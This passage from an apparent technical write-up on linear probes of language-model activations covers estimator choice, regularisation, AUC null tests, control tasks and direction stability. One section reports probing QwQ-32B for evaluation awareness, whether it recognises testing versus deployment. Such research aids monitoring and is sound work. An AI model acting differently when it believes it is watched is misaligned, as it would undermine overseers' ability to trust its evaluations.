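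The best $\lambda$ depends on the data. When Sadeghi and Becker replaced each review with its first 24 words and a fixed closing phrase, the best $\lambda$ for the Llama model rose from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$.

### Filters and patterns

In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, yet Fisher's discriminant gives it a negative weight because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together within each class. Subtracting 0.6 times the second from the first cancels some of the variation unrelated to the label. The class means stay 4 apart while the within-class variance falls from 2.5 to 1.6, which raises the separation from 2.5 to 3.2.

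In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in brain recordings. A filter is the set of weights that reads a variable from the measurements, and a pattern is the way the measurements change with that variable. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies their method, explains that a decoder often gives weight to brain sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. The weights therefore don't reliably show where the signal comes from.

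To convert a filter into a pattern, multiply it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_h$ of all the activations, with both classes pooled, and divide by the variance of the scores:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)} .$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the score's variance. Applied to Fisher's discriminant, the formula returns the difference of means, up to scale. In the example,

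$$\Sigma_h\, w_F = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ -1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 14 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern for the logistic weights is 5 degrees from the difference of means, although the weights themselves are 22 degrees away.

Noise cancelling matters in real activations too. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fitted probes to distinguish factual from hallucinated text across three models and three datasets. The difference of means alone had an average AUC of 0.834. Adding four dimensions at right angles to it raised the average to 0.891, although the class means in the fitting data don't differ along any of the four.

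Lee and colleagues also removed the difference of means from the activations, and the AUC fell to 0.499. The AUC would have fallen sharply however many dimensions the best filter used, because every linear score has the same average in both classes once the class means coincide. The drop therefore does not confirm their claim that the direction is necessary.

The difference of means directly estimates the pattern, so it suits claims about *how* activations differ between states. Claims about how well a linear probe can read the state require a good filter. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means for finding a truth direction. They consider a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature, while the difference of means still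 recovers the truth direction if the feature is equally common among true and false statements. Otherwise, the difference of means also contains part of the second feature's direction.

The best filter also depends on the noise in a particular dataset. Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction only when they tested a probe on heldout statements from the dataset it was fitted on. For other datasets, they used the plain difference of means.

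### How far the estimators agree

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared directions from the difference of means and logistic regression on 400 prompts, half mathematical problems and half factual questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024-dimensional activations, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.85 across layers. It was about 0.99 at the first layer and fell to roughly 0.75 around layer 15, where both directions had an AUC at or near 1.

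Nabi regards this agreement as stronger evidence for a low-dimensional structure than either AUC alone. The evidence is limited because both estimators used the same examples and a penalty draws logistic regression towards the difference of means. The agreement also doesn't show that either estimator would return the same direction on new examples. A classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.991, so the shared direction may largely reflect vocabulary.

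Sadeghi and Becker found less agreement. The cosine between the difference of means and directions near the discriminant end of their family was 0.25 to 0.46, which corresponds to angles of 76 to 63 degrees.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt and a user message with incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain prose, and used the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. Their metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes.

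| Probe | Peak balanced accuracy | Layer of the peak | Mean absolute cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 14 | 1 |
| Fisher's discriminant, lightly regularised | 0.97 | 26 | 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 | 0.069 |

The mean absolute cosine between the discriminant and logistic regression directions was 0.296. The difference of means and the discriminant were almost as far apart as two random directions in about 4,000 dimensions, which have an expected absolute cosine of 0.013.

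Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the three probes equivalent classifiers with "geometrically distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane". This can't be literally true, because a hyperplane has only one normal direction. The probes also don't perform equally well. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which one was in the system prompt reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing.

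Weak regularisation may explain much of the disagreement. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only $10^{-6}$ to each variance. If the average variance $\tau$ in their activations was close to the 0.01 that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same model, they added about $\tau/10{,}000$, a tenth of the smallest $\lambda$ that Sadeghi and Becker tried. Directions with hardly any variance would then dominate the discriminant.

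Still, different directions can classify equally well. In the two-dimensional example, every direction between 0 and 45 degrees below the first axis ranks all eight examples correctly. The wider the gap between the classes, the more directions separate them, which is probably why Nabi's estimators could diverge while both stayed near an AUC of 1.

A second reason is that low-variance coordinates can change the angle between two directions while barely affecting the scores. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 0.01. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) have a cosine of only 0.10, but their scores correlate at 0.995. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two probes use different information. A researcher can check this by correlating the probes' scores on heldout examples.

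### Choosing an estimator by sample size

Correcting for covariance helps only if there are enough fitting data to estimate it. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression on the full activations with a low-rank probe based on partial least squares, which first reduces each activation to a few scores along directions that covary with the label. With two classes, the first of these directions is the difference of means. A probe with three such directions had the higher AUC with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but full logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

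On the complete datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples, the average AUC was 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for a regularised Fisher discriminant and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty from $C = 1$ to $C = 0.001$ raised the AUC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. It is harder to judge how much having any penalty helps, because the paper gives the AUC without one as 0.928 in one table and 0.950 in another. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting lowered the AUC from 0.952 to 0.790, as one would expect if it magnified noise in directions with little variance.

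The difference of means or a low-rank probe is a reasonable starting point with up to about 200 examples, and logistic regression with a strong penalty is a reasonable one with more than about 500. Between those sizes, cross-validation within the fitting data is a way to choose. These thresholds come from one kind of task and will shift with the strength of the signal and the number of dimensions. The difference of means is worth reporting even with a large sample, because it has no penalty to tune. If a regularised probe does much better, the state is readable mainly after the probe cancels noise, and the probe's weights shouldn't be interpreted as the state's activation pattern.

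### Scaling and penalties

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting the direction, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This changes the direction as well as the units. A difference of means computed on standardised activations corresponds, in the original coordinates, to dividing each entry of $\Delta\mu$ by that coordinate's variance. This is a simplified Fisher discriminant that ignores correlations between coordinates, much like the correction that Martorell and Bianchi used for mood. Standardising also changes the effect of a given penalty, so a value such as $C = 0.001$ is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the scaling.

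All these quantities have to come from the fitting data alone. Including the heldout examples when standardising usually does little harm, since it uses no labels. Choosing the penalty or the layer by heldout AUC inflates the result, because it uses the heldout labels.

Including heldout examples in $\Sigma_W$ can invalidate the evaluation, because computing their deviations from the class means requires their labels. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and $\lambda$ is close to zero, the direction is nearly orthogonal to every deviation used to compute the matrix. All heldout positives then get almost the same score as the fitting positives, and likewise for the negatives. The heldout AUC would be 1 even if the labels were random.

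Nested cross-validation avoids these leaks. For each outer fold, the researcher sets it aside, chooses the penalty by cross-validation on the remaining data, recomputes the scaling and direction on all of those data, and scores the outer fold once. The inner folds should keep the same groups together as the outer ones. The chosen penalty may differ considerably between folds. When Sadeghi and Becker chose $\lambda$ separately in two folds for a probe of whether a model could answer a question, one fold in each model gave $3\tau$, while the other gave values as high as $32\tau$.

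## Comparing a heldout AUC with chance

A direction that detects nothing rarely has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on heldout examples. Suppose a researcher fits one probe, at one layer chosen in advance, and gets a heldout AUC of 0.62. Whether this differs from chance depends on which null hypothesis the researcher tests and how widely AUCs vary under that hypothesis. The usual null distributions correspond to different hypotheses.

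### The null standard deviation

The simplest null hypothesis is that the scores are unrelated to the labels, so every way of distributing the labels among the scored examples is equally likely. For the eight scores used earlier to compute an AUC by hand, there are 70 ways to choose which four belong to positives, and 8 of them give an AUC of at least 0.78. An AUC that high would occur by chance 11% of the time, so eight examples are too few to conclude anything from this AUC.

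Larger samples have too many arrangements to list, but the standard deviation of the AUC under this hypothesis has a simple formula:

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}} .$$

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses it to decide whether a probe has detected social bias in a model's activations. The formula is exact if no scores tie and the researcher fixed the direction without using the heldout labels. The distribution of the scores doesn't matter, because the AUC depends only on their order.

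With 50 examples per class, $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{101/30{,}000} \approx 0.058$. The AUC is roughly normal at this sample size, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC above $0.5 + 1.645\,\sigma_0 \approx 0.595$.

| Heldout examples per class | $\sigma_0$ | Threshold, separate heldout set | Threshold, cross-validation ($1.4\,\sigma_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
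| 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

An AUC of 0.62 is therefore consistent with chance with 20 examples per class, but far from chance with 500. With 50 per class, it can be distinguished from chance on a separate heldout set but not under cross-validation. If the classes differ in size, the smaller one limits the precision. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, $\sigma_0$ is 0.092, the same as with 20 of each.

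### Why cross-validated AUCs vary more

In cross-validation, each fold's scores come from a probe fitted on the other folds, and researchers often compute one AUC from all the scores. Each label then helps to fit the probes for other folds and also serves as a test label in its own fold.

Suppose two examples in different folds have similar activations. Training on either one makes the probe more likely to classify the other correctly if their labels match, and incorrectly if they differ. The two predictions therefore tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the AUC vary more.

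A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let the labels $y_i = \pm 1$ be coin tosses and let the probe be a difference of means. Up to a constant factor, example $i$ has the score $s_i = \sum_j y_j\, h_j \cdot h_i$, where $j$ runs over the examples in other folds. The agreement between scores and labels is

$$\sum_i y_i s_i = 2 \sum_{\text{pairs in different folds}} y_i y_j\, h_i \cdot h_j .$$

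Under cross-validation, every pair contributes the same term twice, which doubles that term's standard deviation. With separate fitting data, the two contributions would be uncorrelated, and the standard deviation of their sum would be only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. Cross-validation therefore raises the standard deviation of the sum over all pairs by a factor of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The AUC follows this sum only approximately.

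Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole pipeline, with logistic regression and five folds, on random features unrelated to the labels. The standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times $\sigma_0$, and a test at the nominal 5% level gave false positives 6.7% to 11% of the time. They therefore use $1.4\,\sigma_0$, slightly above the largest of these values, which lowered the false positive rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. This correction was too small when the sample contained duplicates. The standard deviation was then $1.92\,\sigma_0$, and the corrected test still gave false positives 12% of the time.

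Repeating cross-validation with different random folds doesn't produce independent measurements, because every repetition uses the same examples. When Hai and Li averaged five repetitions and divided $\sigma_0$ by $\sqrt{5}$, the false positive rate rose to between 22% and 37%.

### When a bootstrap must resample groups

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose 500 examples per class come from only 20 documents per class, and examples from the same document get almost the same score. The AUC then varies nearly as much as it would with 20 examples per class, so its standard deviation is closer to 0.09 than to 0.018.

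A bootstrap draws a new sample of the original size from the heldout examples, with replacement, and recomputes the AUC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values serves as a confidence interval. Drawing single examples also treats them as independent, which is wrong if several concern the same problem or person and tend to score alike. In that case, the researcher has to draw whole groups, keep all the examples in each, and include a group as many times as it was drawn.

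When nearly every group has only one example, drawing groups gives almost the same interval as drawing single examples. In a contrast Yen studied, the 67 positives were about 63 different people. The interval was 0.866 to 0.939 when he drew people and 0.863 to 0.940 when he drew single examples.

Miglani and colleagues resampled whole problems, but their code merged repeated draws, so a problem drawn three times counted once. Each resample was therefore a subset of the original problems. For an average over 19 problems, as in one of their comparisons, the resulting interval is about a quarter narrower than it should be. They report the error and don't interpret the intervals.

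### What each null tests

Researchers can also estimate the null distribution by simulation, randomising either the labels or the direction.

| Null | What the researcher randomises | What a higher AUC shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, probe refitted | The labels, before fitting | The fitting procedure needs the real labels to reach this AUC |
| Shuffled labels, scores fixed | The heldout labels, after scoring | The scores of this direction are related to the labels |
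| Isotropic random directions | The direction, with every orientation equally likely | The fitted direction does better than an arbitrary one |
| Random directions with the data's covariance | The direction, favouring axes along which activations vary most | It also does better than arbitrary high-variance directions |
| Control task | One label per group, shared by all its examples | The probe does better than it could by recognising groups |

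With $K$ random draws, the p-value is one plus the number of null AUCs at least as extreme as the observed one, divided by $K + 1$. The smallest possible p-value with 100 draws is therefore about 0.01.

Refitting on shuffled labels means repeating every step that uses labels, including the choice of penalty. Shuffling leaves the activations and their covariance unchanged, as *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) notes for its own shuffled-label null. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether medical answers were correct had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, although the best layer in one case still reached 0.622.

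The paper concludes that its probe reads correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", but the test can't establish that. Shuffling removes the labels' relation to everything else, including confounds such as question length, so a probe that relied entirely on a confound would also fall to chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which runs the same control on models of brain recordings, concludes only that the result depends on the labels, and states that the control doesn't exclude leakage or confounding.

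The null distribution may not be centred on 0.5. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which studies programs that language models write from theories, reports one analysis in which 512 shuffles had a mean AUC of 0.436 and a standard deviation of 0.063. The study measures the effect by subtracting this mean from the observed AUC, which made the effect look 0.064 larger than subtracting 0.5 would have.

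Shuffling only the heldout labels takes much less compute than refitting the probes for each shuffle, because the scores stay fixed, and it gives almost the same standard deviation as the formula. It is a valid test of one direction on a separate heldout set, but it is too lenient with cross-validated scores because it doesn't account for the labels' effect on the fitted probes. Miglani and colleagues used 200 such shuffles on cross-validated scores and acknowledge that proper calibration would require refitting.

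Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, simulated a test for whether benchmark items were in a model's training data. When the null hypothesis was true, a bootstrap that kept the fitted probe fixed rejected it up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% when he shuffled the labels and refitted the probe. Refitting the probe isn't always enough. Braun also subtracted an estimated baseline from his statistic, and he kept that baseline fixed across shuffles. When he accounted for the baseline's variation in a test on real models, his only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

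For random directions, researchers usually draw each entry of $w$ from the same normal distribution and scale the vector to length one. Reversing one of these isotropic directions turns an AUC of $a$ into $1 - a$, and both orientations are equally likely, so the expected average AUC is 0.5 for any dataset and only the spread is informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* drew ten such directions at each layer for its contrast between benchmark items and user messages. Their AUCs formed narrow bands around 0.5 at every layer of all six models, so the fitted directions did better than arbitrary ones.

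Random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the data's covariance tend to lie along axes where activations vary a lot. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether a fitted direction moves a model's readout, and compared this random-direction null with one made by shuffling the labels and refitting. Shuffled labels were the stricter null in those tests, but random directions were stricter in Yen's study below.

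### Control tasks

Ordinary shuffling gives every example its own random label, so memorising the fitting examples doesn't help on heldout ones. Shuffling therefore can't show when a probe is recognising something the fitting and heldout examples share, such as a person or a word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising the words and remembering their tags.

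A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. For a small neural network, the figures were 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network could have memorised almost any assignment of tags to words.

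*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to AUCs. Its probes take a hidden state from a model's written reasoning and predict whether patching it in elsewhere leads to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't account for their results.

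*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnaturally easy to memorise. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A high control score therefore shows that a probe could memorise, but not how much it relied on memory for the real task.

### A probe that beat shuffled labels but rarely random directions

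Automatic fact-checkers often have a language model split a text into short claims before checking each one. Yen wanted to know whether the model sometimes replaces what the text says with what it remembers. He applied several nulls to the same probe.

He had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write biographies of 191 well-known people and changed a year in the 176 biographies that contained one. He then asked the model to split them into claims. When the instruction allowed the model to correct facts, 62 of 1,449 claims (4.3%) contradicted the biography in favour of the model's own knowledge. With a neutral instruction, 0.2% did.

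If this is the same internal conflict that arises when a passage contradicts what a model knows, a probe fitted on question answering should detect it here too. Yen fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer on his question-answering activations, this time with the pairs kept together. Without refitting, he then scored the claims at layers 8 to 28 on two contrasts:

- **conflict claims:** 67 claims that contradict their source against legitimate claims
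- **year claims:** 108 claims that restore the true year against 62 that copy the altered one, all written under the same instruction

The AUC reached 0.94 on the conflict claims and 0.98 on the year claims, both at layer 28, the last layer. A label-shuffling test that allowed for the choice of layer gave $p = 0.0005$ for both, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the scores were related to the labels.

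Next, Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 isotropic random directions. On the year claims at layer 28, the middle 95% of the directions' AUCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. The formula, with 108 and 62 examples, gives $\sigma_0 = 0.046$ and a range of 0.41 to 0.59. The random-direction ranges were 0.6 to 0.9 wide at every layer. They included the probe's AUCs of 0.79 at layer 23 and 0.84 at layer 25 on the year claims, and its lowest AUCs on the conflict claims, such as 0.18 at layer 11.

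Yen also fitted probes on the claims themselves, with folds grouped by person, to see how well any linear probe could do. At every layer, these probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on the conflict claims and 0.98 to 1.00 on the year claims. They also reached 1.00 when separating legitimate claims from the altered biographies and legitimate claims from a vaguer set, a contrast that involves no conflict. A linear probe can therefore separate the classes easily in all three contrasts, and at most layers the transferred probe captured far less of the difference.

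To compute p-values, he drew 2,000 new random directions in each of three ways, then used Holm's method to correct for testing 21 layers. Only layer 28 was ever significant.

| Random directions | Corrected p at layer 28, conflict claims | Corrected p at layer 28, year claims |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Covariance of the question-answering activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Covariance of the claim activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

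If Yen had fixed layer 28 in advance, he would have needed no correction, and the probe would have beaten all three sets at the 5% level. With layer 20, which an earlier version of his selection method picked, the AUC on the year claims would have been 0.63, well inside the random range.

Shuffling the question-answering labels and refitting was a weaker test here than using isotropic directions. Before correction, the probe exceeded the shuffled-label range at five layers on the conflict claims and four on the year claims, but it exceeded the isotropic range at only two layers and one, respectively. Yen had decided before running the nulls that the probe should beat them at half the layers or more, and it did not.

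The result at layer 28 may still reflect a real signal. On claims that involve recalling or copying but no conflict, the probe's AUC at that layer was only 0.665, so the difference between recall and copying probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the probe also separated altered from vague biographies with an AUC of 0.76, and Yen did not test whether it was detecting the model's next-token prediction instead of a conflict.

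### Why an arbitrary direction can score far from 0.5

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, Hai and Li give the AUC of any fixed direction as

$$\text{AUC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expression in brackets is the separation along $w$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$. It is zero only if the class means coincide along $w$. If the classes differ at all, almost every direction has an AUC at least slightly different from 0.5.

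The size of the difference depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Suppose the within-class variance is equal in every dimension and the separation along the best direction is 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92. A random direction at angle $\theta$ to the best one then has a separation of $2\cos\theta$.

- With 4,096 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ lies within 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so the random AUCs run from about 0.48 to 0.52.
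- With three dimensions, every value of $\cos\theta$ between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the middle 95% of the AUCs runs from 0.09 to 0.91.

The agreement with Yen's range is a coincidence, since nobody has measured the effective number of dimensions in his data. But his claims are short statements taken from similar biographies, so they probably vary in only a few major ways. If a few high-variance axes dominate the scores and the classes differ along them, a random direction will often separate the classes well, with either class scoring higher. Yen suspects this but did not test it.

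Collecting ten times as many claims of the same kind would reduce $\sigma_0$ from 0.046 to about 0.015, but the random AUCs would still range from about 0.1 to 0.9, because their spread reflects a real difference between the classes.

The appropriate null therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a linear probe can read the label on the contrast it was fitted on, the right comparison is a probe refitted on shuffled labels, even if random directions can read the label too. If the claim is that a direction fitted on other data detects the same state in this data, the direction also has to have a higher AUC than random directions.

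Getting a similar score on every run doesn't answer this objection. When Yen had the model write all the claims again five times, the standard deviation of the AUC at any one layer in his main results was only 0.004 to 0.025. But a fixed random direction would also give nearly the same AUC each time, because the difference between the classes along it stays the same. The small spread shows that the measurement has little noise, but it doesn't show what the direction detects.

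### An evaluation-awareness probe against ten random directions

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, report a clearer gap between a probe and random directions. They asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B whether a text came from testing or deployment, and supplied both answers for each of 280 texts. The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. They then scored 120 new texts, 60 from testing and 60 from deployment, without supplying an answer.

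At layer 63, the probe's AUC was 0.81, and ten random directions had AUCs of 0.48 ± 0.10. The formula gives $\sigma_0 = 0.053$, so the probe's AUC is almost six standard deviations above 0.5 and its scores are clearly related to the labels. The random directions' AUCs vary about twice as much as the formula predicts. This suggests that the two kinds of text differ along many directions, though much less than Yen's claims do.

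The probe's AUC is 3.3 standard deviations above the random directions' average, but ten random directions can't establish a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Feng and colleagues also chose layer 63 because it had the highest AUC of the 63 layers on these same 120 texts. No layer was selected to maximise the random directions' AUC, so the comparison favours the probe.

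## Why a weak heldout AUC counts against a stable direction

A direction is stable if refitting the probe on other examples of the same state gives nearly the same direction. The heldout AUC comes from a single fit, so it measures stability only indirectly. Sampling error makes fits disagree, and it also tilts each fit away from the direction that best separates the classes, which lowers the AUC. A simple model shows how strong this link is and when it fails.

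### From separation to AUC

Suppose the scores of the positives and the negatives follow normal distributions with means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and variances $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative is then also normally distributed, with mean $m_+ - m_-$ and variance $\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is greater than zero, which gives a version of Hai and Li's formula that allows unequal variances:

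$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, another name for the separation along the direction. The within-class variance is the average of the two classes' variances. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary. Separations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 give AUCs of 0.64, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. The smallest separation that Martorell and Bianchi reported for their mood directions, 1.54, corresponds to an AUC of 0.86.

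Only the scores have to be normally distributed, not the activations. A score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers, so it is often close to normal even if the individual numbers aren't. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked this in three models on 24 datasets. Skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution, was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases. The measured AUCs were close to the curve the formula predicts.

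### How sampling error tilts the direction

Suppose activations have $d$ dimensions, the within-class standard deviation is 1 in every direction, and the true class means are a distance $\delta$ apart. A researcher fits the difference of means on $n$ examples per class.

Each class average misses the true mean by an error with variance $1/n$ in every coordinate, so the error in the difference has variance $2/n$. That is small, but the squared errors add up over all the coordinates to about $2d/n$. In many dimensions a random error is nearly at right angles to any fixed vector, including the true difference. By Pythagoras, the fitted difference then has length $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}$, and its cosine with the true direction is

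$$c = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}} .$$

Along the fitted direction, the class means are only $\delta c$ apart, so the heldout AUC is about $\Phi(\delta c/\sqrt{2})$. Two fits on separate samples have independent errors, which are also nearly at right angles to each other. The only thing the two fits have in common is the true difference, and their cosine is about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2d/n} = c^2 .$$

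Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, prove the corresponding result for a classifier's error rate. When $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion and the classes are equal in size, the error rate approaches $\Phi(-\delta c/2)$, with the same $c$.

| True separation $\delta$ | Dimensions | Fitting examples per class | Heldout AUC | Cosine between two fits |
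|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

With a true separation of 2, the AUC can't exceed 0.92, no matter how many examples the researcher collects. With 100 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, the AUC is only 0.62, and a second sample of the same size would give a direction about 87 degrees from the first.

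For a given true separation, the AUC therefore determines how well two fits agree. Solving the AUC formula for $c^2$ gives

$$c^2 = \frac{2\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\right]^2}{\delta^2},$$

which for an AUC of 0.62 is about $0.19/\delta^2$. Suppose a researcher reports this AUC but claims that the state shifts activations by at least one standard deviation. Leaving aside the sampling error of the AUC itself, the claim implies that two fits would have a cosine of at most 0.19. The larger the claimed shift, the less stable the fitted direction must be.

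A moderately good AUC doesn't guarantee stability either. The AUC depends on $c$, but the agreement between two fits depends on $c^2$, which is always smaller. With 1,000 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, each fit has an AUC of 0.79, but the two fits are about 71 degrees apart.

### Why the effective number of dimensions matters

In real activations, a class average is uncertain mainly along the high-variance axes, so thousands of nearly constant dimensions add little error. Wang and Jiang also give a version of the result for correlated coordinates. With $n$ examples per class, the separation along a fitted difference of means is about

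$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W\, \Delta\mu + \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W^2)}} .$$

The term $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$, and it replaces $d$ in the simple model. Because the variances are squared, the largest ones dominate. A hundred axes with variance 1 contribute 100 to the sum, while another 3,996 axes with variance 0.05 contribute about 10.

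In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although the Llama model's activations have 8,192. With 100 effective dimensions and a separation of 2, a hundred examples per class give an AUC of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.67 between fits. Real activations are probably closer to this case than to the 4,096-dimensional one. That would help explain how Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained a robust correctness direction from only 160 questions. At the same separation, 80 examples per class in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions would give an AUC of about 0.61.

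The effective number of dimensions depends on the model, the texts, and the definition used, so a researcher shouldn't reuse an estimate from one dataset on another. Measuring how well separate fits agree doesn't require estimating this number.

### When a weak AUC comes with a stable direction

The last row of the table shows that a weak AUC does not always mean an unstable direction. The class means are only 0.45 standard deviations apart, but with 20,000 examples per class and 100 dimensions, the fitted direction nearly matches the true direction, and two fits have a cosine of 0.95. The AUC is still only 0.62 because the two classes' scores overlap heavily even along the true direction, so more fitting data would not raise it.

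Probes for diabetes risk show such a ceiling, though a higher one. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) described 768 patients to four models using eight measurements each, such as age and glucose concentration. They fitted difference-of-means probes to predict which patients had a diabetes label, keeping each patient in a single fold. The AUCs levelled off at 0.81 to 0.83, and conventional classifiers reach about 0.83 on the same dataset. The measurements apparently don't distinguish the patients any better than this, so fitting the direction more accurately would hardly help.

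A weak AUC can therefore mean that the direction is unstable, or that it is stable but the classes differ little along it. To find out which, a researcher can measure split-half agreement:

1. Divide the fitting data into two halves at random, keeping all examples from the same problem, person or document together.
2. Fit the direction separately on each half and compute the cosine between the two fits.
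3. Repeat this for many random divisions and average the cosines.

Each half has only $n/2$ examples per class, so the average cosine $r_{1/2}$ understates how well two fits on the full amount of data would agree. In the simple model, the cosine for full-sized fits is

$$r = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}} .$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate a test's reliability from the correlation between its two halves. Since $r$ estimates $c^2$, dividing the separation along the fitted direction by $\sqrt{r}$ also estimates the true separation.

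In the stable example with an AUC of 0.62, the directions computed from two halves of 10,000 examples per class have a cosine of 0.91. The formula converts this to 0.95, which gives an estimated true separation of $0.44/\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.45$. In the unstable example with the same AUC, the directions from two halves of 50 examples per class have a cosine of 0.02. The cosine between two unrelated directions in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.016, so a single split could easily produce 0.02 by chance.

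When the agreement is that low, dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ is meaningless, and the researcher can't tell whether there is no real difference or too few examples to fit one well. Collecting more fitting data can help, because both the agreement and the AUC should rise if the difference is real. Shuffling the labels separately in each half and refitting shows what agreement to expect by chance, which matters because unrelated directions have larger cosines when the data have few effective dimensions.

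### The reliability ceiling on comparisons between directions

Researchers often compare directions fitted on different datasets to see whether a model represents a state in the same way in both. The cosine between such directions can be low simply because each contains sampling error. If the true directions have cosine $\rho$, and fits to datasets A and B agree with independent refits at $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected cosine between the fitted directions is about

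$$\rho\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B} .$$

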